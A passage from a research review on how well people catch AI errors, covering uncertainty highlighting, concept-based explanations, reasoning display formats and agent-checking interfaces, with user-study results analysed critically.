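These gains do not show that people became better at catching errors, because a false claim that had been removed from a biography could no longer mislead the person judging it. Removing false claims before anyone reads them is clearly useful if the checking system is reliable. But an overseer who wants to know how often a model goes wrong also needs to see what the system removed. Any errors the system misses will also remain in a text that people trust more than before.

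### Ranking the places to check

People naturally look for doubt at several levels. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed uncertain in long answers from a language model, the participants marked single words, sentences, whole passages and connections between statements. One person noticed that an answer described an object as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Either date might look plausible alone, so a reader needs both to see the problem.

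Their tool, U-Lens, therefore marks units of several sizes and lists them in order of priority. For words, sentences and passages, it estimates how likely a unit is to be unsupported:

S = 1 − σ(β₀ + β·x + γ)

Here x is a set of signals recorded while the model wrote the unit, and β gives each signal a weight. The term γ depends on the type of unit, so a word and a sentence with the same signals can get different scores. β₀ is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers set the weights from 7,059 units that another model had labelled as supported or unsupported using web searches. These labels tie the score to whether past claims were supported, which addresses the main weakness of raw word probabilities.

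In the test, 18 people each reviewed two answers before passing them on to an imagined teammate. They could make only five checks per answer. They reviewed one answer with U-Lens and the other with a label of low, medium or high support beside each sentence. U-Lens and the sentence labels used the same scoring method.

With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with sentence labels (p < 0.001). They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with sentence labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

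Better targeting can still matter a good deal when time is short. If people judged errors and correct statements equally well, those rates would mean they correctly identified about 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and 2.0 with sentence labels. The smaller units probably explain only part of this difference, because U-Lens, unlike the sentence labels, also ranked the targets, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Participants often said the ranking helped, because the labels marked too many sentences and left them to decide where to start.

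Six of the 18 participants feared that following the marks would break up their reading or weaken their grasp of the whole text, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Another said there was "no way I would verify that sentence" if U-Lens missed an error in it. Mei and colleagues measured how well people used their five checks, but did not report how many errors remained in the unchecked text.

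## Do explanations in human concepts expose errors?

Explanations in human concepts can expose an error when the model has misidentified a concept that a person can check. In a study of 705 people, a list of concepts helped participants catch a model's mistakes about emails, but not about birds. A model can also identify every concept correctly and still combine them into a wrong answer. The list then looks correct, and researchers have hardly tested whether people notice the error.

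A word score or heat map shows which parts of the input the model used, and a concept explanation also shows how the model interpreted them. For a photograph of a bird, a heat map might highlight the chest, while a concept explanation might read "striped chest: absent", which anyone can check against the photograph.

### Two routes to a concept

The first route starts with a finished network that nobody designed to use concepts. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in 2018. To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would:

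1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers for each picture.
3. Fit a flat boundary between the two sets of lists. The direction from the boundary towards the striped pictures is the concept's vector, v.
4. Check, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score.

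Step 4 uses this formula:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, and h turns that activity into the zebra score. ∇h lists how strongly the score responds to each number in the layer. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, ∇h is (2, −1), and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

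A TCAV score describes how a network treats a whole class of pictures. An overseer could use it to discover that a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, and so expect mistakes on wolves without snow. The score does not show whether the classifier got a particular photograph wrong.

The vector also depends on the pictures chosen in step 1. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for 32 concepts in the same network twice, each time from a different collection of labelled pictures. Both sets of vectors were good at picking out pictures that contained the concept, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the average similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

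Other concept methods had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that linked labelled concepts to a classifier's predictions. The formula explained "hockey arena" by concepts such as grandstand, goal and ice rink when they used one collection of labelled pictures, but by "plaything" and "road" when they used the other. An overseer who saw the second explanation might conclude that the classifier was badly flawed, when the fault could lie in the choice of pictures. An overseer could also make the opposite mistake and trust a flawed classifier. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) found that many visually convincing concept explanations do not match how the model works.

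The second route builds the concepts into the model. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These work in two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The first stage, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values, c. The second stage, f, computes the answer y from that list alone, so the concepts determine the answer, which a TCAV score cannot guarantee. In an intervention, a person who disagrees with a concept value replaces it, and the model computes a new answer, f(c̃), from the corrected list, c̃.

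### Wrong concepts and wrong combinations

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a bottleneck model that distinguishes two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Their model has six concepts. This simplified version has three, with invented weights:

score = 2 × striped chest + 0.5 × white throat − 1 × warm-coloured eyebrow

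Each concept counts as +1 if the model detects it and −1 if it doesn't. A positive score means "Savannah", and a negative one means "Le Conte's". All the birds in the table are Savannah sparrows.

| | Striped chest | White throat | Warm eyebrow | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A, read correctly | yes | yes | no | 3.5 | Savannah |
| Bird A, stripes missed | no | yes | no | −0.5 | Le Conte's |
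| Bird B, read correctly | yes | yes | yes | 1.5 | Savannah |
| Bird B, read correctly, eyebrow weight −3 | yes | yes | yes | −0.5 | Le Conte's |

In the second row, the model fails to detect the stripes. Even someone who has never heard of either bird can see them in the photograph and switch that concept on, which changes the model's answer to "Savannah".

In the last row, the model has learned to give the eyebrow too much weight. It identifies all three concepts correctly but gives the wrong answer, so checking the concepts against the photograph will only reassure the reader. Switching the eyebrow off would raise the score to 5.5 and change the answer, which would reveal how much the answer depends on it. But the reader would still need to know enough about sparrows to recognise that the model relies on the eyebrow too much.

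The display can also hide part of the reason for the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues' model works with concept strengths between −1 and 1, but the screen shows only whether it detected each concept. With the original weights, a bird with strengths of −0.1, 0.9 and −0.9 scores 1.15, while a bird with strengths of −0.9, 0.1 and −0.1 scores −1.65. The screen would show "no, yes, no" for both birds, even though the model gives them opposite answers. The researchers warned participants that this could happen.

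### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with people recruited online. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Some of the model's concepts pointed to fraud, such as "time pressure" and "problem alert", and others pointed to a legitimate email, such as "operational tone" and "reply request". In the other experiment, 342 people identified the two sparrows.

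The researchers divided participants into four groups. One had no AI, one saw only the model's answer, one saw the answer with its six concepts, and one could also change the concepts and see whether the answer changed. Everyone judged ten items without feedback, and the model was wrong on two. The table shows how often people gave the right answer. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published averages and statistical results and could be off by a few points.

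| | No AI | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts can be changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Emails the model got right | ≈79% | ≈88% | ≈87% | ≈88% |
| Emails the model got wrong | ≈66% | 55% | 68% | ≈63% |
| All birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds the model got wrong | ≈69% | ≈55% | ≈50% | 60% |

With emails, people who saw the concepts caught 68% of the model's errors, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). That p-value is corrected for 12 comparisons, so it is stronger evidence than an uncorrected 0.047 would be. The concepts did not make people noticeably more likely to reject right answers, and d′, which measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.6. This is one of the few cases where an explanation seems to have improved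 that ability.

The experiment used only six emails that the model had misclassified, so a couple of unusual ones could have influenced the result. People with no AI also did about as well on those six emails as people who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem to have undone the harm from seeing the model's wrong answer without helping people find errors they would have missed on their own.

In bird identification, the concepts helped only when the model was right. People who saw them caught about half of the model's errors, no more than people who saw only its answer, and probably fewer than people with no AI (p = 0.058). The concepts mainly made people more willing to accept the model's answer. This is understandable, because someone who can't tell sparrows apart has little basis for questioning a list of plausible features.

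Bogani and colleagues emphasise overall accuracy, which rose from 73% without AI to 82% with concept explanations and 83% when people could change the concepts. But a person who accepted every model answer without reading it would have scored 80%, so most of the gain came from following a model that was usually right.

The researchers also excluded 38% of the participants in the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed were in the group with no AI. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful, so the results would overstate how well people do without AI.

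### When people correct the concepts

Participants often left wrong concepts unchanged. In the email experiment, those who could change the concepts changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% and 5%. Features such as a striped chest are easier to judge than an email's tone. Two of the researchers who labelled the concepts did so independently, and they agreed on 90% of the bird labels, compared with 74% of the email labels.

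About a third of the participants never changed a concept. In the bird experiment, the participants who did change concepts still left about half of the wrong concepts uncorrected.

People were right about birds 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). Detection of the model's errors rose from 60% to 65%.

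People who choose to use an extra feature may simply be more diligent. The researchers doubt this explains everything, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment did not improve accuracy as much. They think the benefit depends on concepts that people can easily identify.

The second stages of the two models suggest another explanation. The bird model classified all 59 of its test photographs correctly when given the true concepts, so anyone who corrected its concepts could expect the right answer. The email model was right 93% of the time with the true concepts and 92.3% with its own, so correcting its concepts would hardly have made it more accurate.

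This also limits what the bird experiment can show about oversight. All of that model's mistakes on the test photographs came from wrong concepts, which a person can see. A model that combined correct concepts badly would be a much harder test.

### Do wrong concepts make people reject right answers?

A model can get a concept wrong and still give the right answer. For example, if the simplified sparrow model missed Bird A's white throat, the score would drop from 3.5 to 2.5, but the answer would still be right. Someone who treats every wrong concept as a sign of a wrong answer would raise a false alarm.

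Such cases are probably common, because a concept can be harder for software to recognise than the thing it is meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with the same bird photographs that Bogani and colleagues used. On a measure where 100% is perfect, the median score was 65.9% for recognising species and 2.3% for concepts. In their tests with scenes, "bathroom" was easier to recognise than any of the five concepts that explained it, including "toilet" and "bathtub".

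Bogani and colleagues looked at how people reacted when the bird model gave the right species but had up to two concepts wrong. Each extra wrong concept multiplied the odds of following the right answer by about 0.7 for people who could only look at the concepts, and by about 1.2 for people who could change them. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither multiplier was reliably different from 1 (no effect). The researchers call the analysis exploratory and probably too small. Visible mistakes may lead people to reject correct answers, but this analysis doesn't establish that.

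Trust questionnaires showed little difference between the groups, except on the statement that the system could do the task better than a human novice. In both experiments, people who had changed concepts agreed with this less than people who saw only the model's answer. This doubt was misplaced, because the model was right 80% of the time and people without AI were right 73% to 76%.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

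When Koh and colleagues introduced bottleneck models, they showed that using software to replace wrong concepts with the true ones made the model's answers more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the replacements in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

In the first experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images. The doctors could adjust the concepts, and 7 of the 12 did so at least once.

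Doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time when they changed no concepts, 12 points more than its accuracy. When they did change concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that doctors who changed no concepts trusted the model too much, while changing concepts helped doctors trust it about as much as it deserved.

The first part of that conclusion has some support. A doctor who got every image right would agree with a 70% accurate model on 70% of the images. If the model was equally accurate on the cases where doctors changed nothing, then 82% agreement means that doctor and model gave the same wrong diagnosis in at least 12% of those cases. But a misleading image can lead both to the same error independently, and the experiment had no group of doctors working without AI to show how often that happened.

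The second part is weaker because the doctors chose when to adjust the concepts. They had little reason to do so when the model's diagnosis matched their own, so disagreement may have led to the changes rather than the changes making doctors more critical. Accuracy hardly differed, at 78.6% for doctors who changed concepts at some point and 78.0% for those who never did.

The corrections mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the model's concepts, but its diagnoses did not generally improve. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. If so, this is a practical example of the problem in the last row of the sparrow table, and the doctors could not fix it by correcting the concepts.

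In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The model read the cards, reported concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. In testing, one version recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. Each version was paired with four kinds of display, giving eight groups of 13 players.

| Share of moves that were correct | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
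|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts shown | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but never did | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts made better moves than players who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, one-sided). The gain was larger with the more accurate model, which fits the idea that concepts encourage people to follow advice. Changing concepts made no reliable difference to accuracy.

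Furby and colleagues warn that changing concepts can lead lay people to trust a model too much, because it raised agreement with the model's recommendations without clearly raising accuracy. This warning is based on little data. Players changed concepts on only about 60 moves, and they agreed with the original recommendation on 46 of those and with the final one on 50.

The risk is still plausible. Players with the more accurate model mostly seemed to be exploring, and many of the concepts they changed were already correct. A player who changes a correct hand total out of curiosity will get a recommendation for the wrong hand. If they follow it, they will make a mistake that their own change introduced.

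### How many concepts, and how fine?

People have to check a concept before they can correct it, and long lists make checking harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 crowd workers explanations with different numbers of concepts. The workers recognised an average of 72% of the relevant concepts in each image when shown 8 concepts, but only 57% when shown 32. Most preferred no more than 32, whereas existing methods often used hundreds and some used thousands.

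The preferred limit of 32 concepts is therefore too high for finding errors. People missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when there were only eight, and someone who overlooks a feature in the picture is unlikely to notice that the model got it wrong. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts for this reason, and participants still failed to correct most of the wrong ones.

The concepts also did little to help people predict the model's answers. People were right 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 60% with examples of similar pictures, but results varied so widely between people that Ramaswamy and colleagues see little or no advantage for concepts.

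Concepts can also be coarse or fine. "Bird", "chest" and "dark streaks on the chest" could all describe the same part of a photograph. In crowdsourced experiments from 2021, people estimated a classifier's predictions better when explanations balanced coarse and fine concepts. The 2023 paper on *CRAFT*, a method that splits concepts into smaller ones, also stresses the right level of granularity. CRAFT's explanations helped people in two of three test scenarios, but no method tested helped in the third.

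A middle level may well be a good starting point for a display. But people who predict a model well do not always catch its errors, as the apartment experiments showed. Nobody appears to have varied the size of the concepts and counted how many wrong answers people caught.

### When a closer match is a bad sign

Some methods show a concept as a set of similar pictures, and the reader must work out what the pictures have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people interpret such sets. Thirty-three participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each judgement came with five pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had detected in the scene.

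Suppose the original scene shows someone walking on the tracks. A precise set would show five people walking on tracks. A more general set would show people walking, standing or sitting on tracks, which suggests that the AI has identified what makes the scene dangerous. The table gives the average ratings out of 100.

| What the five pictures showed | Rating of the AI |
|---|---|
| Same action, same position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
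| Various actions, same position | 54.8 |
| The same wrong action each time, same position | 56.6 |
| Same action, various positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature in common, such as clothing | 31.9 |

People strongly penalised an AI that seemed to ignore where the person was, but they did not distinguish an AI that generalised sensibly over actions from one that got the action wrong every time. When they described what the AI had seen, nearly all of them mentioned the position, but only about a third of the descriptions of these two kinds of set included an action. This suggests that a wrong concept is easy to miss if the reader isn't paying attention to that feature.

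In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) then tested a feature that should not matter. Their 59 participants saw a similar simulated AI and five pictures for each judgement. The pictures either matched the original scene or varied in the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing and the background.

| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
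|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The pictures supposedly resembled the original scene in whatever the AI had used for its judgement. If all five had the same background, the AI was relying on the background. Such a set is more precise because it matches the original scene more closely, but it indicates a worse model. An AI that recognises danger partly by the scenery may fail at a different station. Image classifiers make this kind of mistake, for example by failing to recognise cows on a beach.

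People should therefore have rated the AI lower when the background stayed the same, but on average they did not. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no preference of 5 points or more, 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred a varied one. Yet an instruction video had warned participants that pictures could be too similar and that such an AI might not cope with other images.

The preference was worst where the AI seemed to use the background instead of the right features. When distance and direction varied but the action stayed the same, people gave the AI higher ratings if the background also stayed the same (p < 0.001). Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have wanted at least something to match. Another possibility is that they rated how important each feature was for danger and ignored the background as irrelevant, which would be sensible for judging danger but a poor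 way to check what an AI relies on.

The participants may also have had a reasonable excuse, because all the photographs came from one railway test site and a repeated background might not have seemed significant. But an exact repeat is easy to see. A real model might rely on something less obvious, such as sunny weather, and its pictures would then share no single background for a reader to notice.

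Neither railway study measured whether the pictures helped people detect errors, because participants said whether the AI's judgement was correct before they saw the five pictures. In Müller's study, when people disagreed with the AI, their ratings did not differ reliably between pictures that were precise, were general or showed a wrong action. The studies do show that people can look at evidence of a flaw and not count it against the model.

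Müller and Klausing point out that concept explanations have helped people detect a model's biases in earlier studies. Those studies typically isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on a medical scan. A small picture of a watermark leaves little doubt about what the model used, but five railway scenes contain many features, and the reader has to work out which one matters. Smaller units of explanation may well be better for exposing hidden cues of this kind.

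The earlier evidence is also less uniform than that summary suggests. One paper they cite in support is *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022). The word "unknown" matters for oversight because a person who already suspects that a model relies on watermarks can test for that concept with TCAV, but TCAV doesn't reveal reliance on a concept that nobody thought to test.

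## How should a model's reasoning be divided for checking?

Short, separate steps are a sensible default, but there is little evidence for them. Two experiments gave students reasoning that contained planted errors and was presented in several formats. Plain steps came last in one experiment and first in the other, largely because the researchers compared them with different alternatives. Both experiments used short reasoning with a single wrong step, which is much easier to check than the long reasoning of current models.

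### One wrong step in five formats

In this invented problem, a bakery bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls. Four rolls on each tray burn, and the rest go into bags of 8. The bakery bakes 60 rolls, loses 20 and fills 5 bags. The model subtracts 4 burnt rolls instead of 20 and answers 7 bags.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain steps | 1. The bakery bakes 5 × 12 = 60 rolls. 2. Without the 4 burnt rolls, 60 − 4 = 56 are left. 3. They fill 56 ÷ 8 = 7 bags. |
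| Plan, then solution | Plan: count the rolls, take away the burnt ones, divide by the bag size. Solution: 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 4 = 56; 56 ÷ 8 = 7. |
| Ordered subproblems | How many rolls does the bakery bake? 60. How many are left without the burnt ones? 60 − 4 = 56. How many bags do they fill? 56 ÷ 8 = 7. |
| Pseudo-code | baked = 5 × 12; burnt = 4; good = baked − burnt; bags = good ÷ 8 |
| Graph | "5 trays" and "12 per tray" lead to "60 baked"; "60 baked" and "4 burnt" lead to "56 good"; "56 good" and "8 per bag" lead to "7 bags" |

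Every calculation in the table is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error. The plan is also correct and might reassure someone who reads it first. The subproblems leave out the key step of working out how many rolls burn. The code has a separate line for the burnt rolls, which a reader can compare with "on each tray". In the graph, "5 trays" leads to the rolls baked but not to the burnt ones, and a careful reader might notice the missing link.

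Researchers devised most of these formats to prompt models for better answers. Few experiments have tested whether the formats also help people check those answers.

### Interactive steps, code and graphs

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues ran the larger of the two experiments, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They analysed results from 125 students, each of whom used one of four formats: ordinary text, interactive steps, interactive code or an interactive graph. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths questions, and the solutions had four to seven steps. A language model labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution and then built all four formats from those labels, so every format presented the same solutions.

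Each student judged ten solutions. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. Students who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| | Ordinary text | Interactive steps | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
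| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on the first two measures. They did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in speed. (The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, localisation and time, which must be a copying error in at least two places. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures and still favour the interactive formats.)

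The interactive steps are the most informative case because they presented the reasoning in words and divided it as the ordinary text did. They outperformed ordinary text by 7 percentage points, while the graph outperformed it by 12. Dividing the reasoning differently can therefore account for at most 5 points of the graph's advantage, and that 5-point difference could be due to chance.

The rest of the gain must come from what the interactive formats added. They showed the question beside the reasoning, summarised its key numbers, gave each variable its own colour and let students move through the solution with buttons. Colour alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Nguyen and colleagues' students caught fewer errors when colours linked an answer to the question. Keeping the question and its numbers in view seems a more likely cause, because people can spot many errors only by comparing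 the reasoning with the question. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the additions separately.

The mix of solutions weakens the experiment, because each student saw nine wrong solutions and only one correct one. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement. With about 31 judgments of correct solutions per format, the experiment also provides very little evidence about false alarms.

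The localisation results are more convincing. A guess among four to seven steps is right only 14% to 25% of the time, so extra suspicion alone would not easily raise localisation accuracy by 19 points. The interactive formats probably helped students find errors.

The researchers say a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought would cause fatigue. Using fewer kinds of error would have avoided the problem. The experiment would have lost little, because each student saw only one example of each kind and there was no significant difference between formats for any single kind.

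### Plans and subproblems

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six non-interactive formats: a direct answer, plain steps, plans, ordered subproblems, several independent chains of reasoning with a majority vote, and a solution based on a general template. GPT-5 wrote each version from a different prompt. The problems covered school maths, logic puzzles and questions that require facts from several texts.

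The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some versions. For the error-finding task, each of the 50 students saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

The percentages in the paper come from small counts, so they are less decisive than they look. The last column shows how many students found each format the most helpful overall. Another five saw no difference.

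| | Errors detected | False alarms | Wrong step located | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
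| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

In the detection and false-alarm columns, "I cannot determine" counts as flagging an error. The localisation column includes only wrong solutions for which the student picked a step.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check better with plain steps. However, plans received only two more votes than plain steps. The false alarm counts, two and five, could easily differ by chance (p ≈ 0.4 on an exact test). Students detected at least 92% of errors in every format, and their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.6 with plain steps and 2.4 with plans, a difference of about a third of its standard error.

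The gap in localisation is harder to dismiss. Students correctly located the error in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and in 12 of 21 with plans (p ≈ 0.004, or about 0.06 after correction for all 15 pairs of formats). Plans might cause this gap if the solution repeats an error from the plan, because a student could reasonably point to either place.

But the researchers planted errors in only six plain-step solutions and six plans, and the errors were not identical across formats. Two or three difficult errors among the plans could have produced most of the gap. As slight evidence of this, none of the 12 students who located the error in a plan correctly named its kind, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

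The result is not evidence against structure in general either, because students located 19 of 21 errors using ordered subproblems, which impose as much structure as a plan.

### Why plain steps came last in one experiment and first in the other

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between formats | How the same solution appeared on screen | The reasoning text itself |
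| Alternatives to plain steps | Interactive steps, code and graph | Five other formats, none interactive |
| Tasks | School maths | School maths, factual questions, logic |
| Kinds of planted error | Nine | Two |
| Share of solutions with an error | 90% | 43% |
| Problems per student in the error task | Ten | One, in six formats |
| Wrong solutions judged per format | About 280 | 24 to 46 |

Plain steps are the only format tested in both experiments. They could easily be better than a plan and worse than interactive steps, so the rankings do not contradict each other. Nobody appears to have compared a plan with an interactive graph on the same errors.

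The experiments also differed in how easy the errors were to find. Lim and colleagues' students had probably seen a problem's correct answer by the time they reached its third or fourth version. This may be why they detected nearly all the errors, which left little room for any format to do better. Zhou and colleagues' students saw a new problem each time.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues deserves more weight on finding errors, because it collected several times as many judgements and kept the content of the solutions the same. It supports showing the question, the key numbers and the current step together on the screen. The choice between words, code and a graph seems to matter less, at least for short maths problems. There is no evidence that a plan at the start helps people catch errors. Both experiments have too few judgements to show whether the formats differ in false alarms.

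### What planted errors leave out

When a solution has exactly one wrong step, a person can check it by reading each step until they find the wrong one. This works less well when the problem is something the model left out.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured this with 800 people, each of whom read one explanation of an AI system's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. When the researchers planted an error, people flagged 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step. They flagged 15.5% of explanations with no planted error. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for missing premises or steps.

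People were worst at noticing omissions, which were also the most common fault in explanations that six AI models wrote without planted errors. Roughly 56% to 68% of those explanations left something out. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case accepting the explanation was not entirely a mistake.

Cutting an explanation into smaller steps gives the reader more to check but is unlikely to reveal a step the model left out. The bakery error is of this kind, since the model never works out how many rolls burned. A list of what a complete answer needs might expose such gaps better than a list of what the model did.

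Results from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, point in that direction. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check answers that an agent had found by browsing the web (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). The agent had made all the errors itself. The three displays were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

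| | Flowchart | Text with evidence | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

A graph-like display therefore came last here, although the graph came first with maths problems. The maths graph included every number and operation, so the error was always visible somewhere, but the flowchart summarised what the agent did, and a summary can hide a mistake in how the agent carried out an action. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable.

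This evidence is weak because each display was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart may have had the harder tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also built the checklist into a fuller interface and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy was 77% with it and 73% with the agent's ordinary list of steps, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

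An earlier part of the same research shows that people can miss an agent's own errors. The agent was asked to compare the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes. In 6 of 12 runs, it failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and there was no false calculation for the others to catch.

### Does the full reasoning help more than a summary?

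Studies also tend to plant errors in problems that people could solve themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) instead used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of its participants. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered the problems, and half of the answers each participant saw were wrong. Groups of 25 saw the answers alone, with a summary of the model's reasoning, or with the full reasoning.

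| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The full reasoning made people accept more right answers without changing how often they caught wrong ones. A somewhat informative explanation would produce this pattern, although Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative". The groups were too small to settle whether the reasoning was informative, as the difference in d′ between the full reasoning and the answer alone is only about one and a half times its standard error.

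Most users cannot choose between a summary and the full text of a model's reasoning. As of March 2026, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) includes this survey and describes a tool for checking long reasoning.

### A tool for reasoning with a hundred steps

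The tool, ReasonDiag, is for reasoning that runs from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. It processes the text in four stages:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences and label the role of each, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.
2. For each sentence that makes a checkable claim, find the earlier sentences it depends on.
3. Search the web for evidence for or against factual claims.
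4. Translate each inference into formal logic and use a solver, a program that tests logical statements, to see whether the conclusion follows.

The user then sees the reasoning at several levels of detail. A line of dots represents the individual steps, and red arcs connect each suspected error to the later steps that rely on it. Below the dots, a diagram groups the steps into sections with short summaries. The full text appears alongside, with the suspect sentences in red.

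The arcs address a problem that the short formats didn't have. In one example, DeepSeek R1 recalled a baseball statistic and added that it was not sure. Later sentences repeated the statistic as fact. Someone who read only those sentences would see nothing wrong, but a link back to the original sentence shows that the statistic was a guess. For long reasoning, showing what each step depends on may be more useful than finding the ideal step size.

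Chen and colleagues tested the automatic checks on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled.

| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (recall) | 80% | 66% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 31% | 43% |

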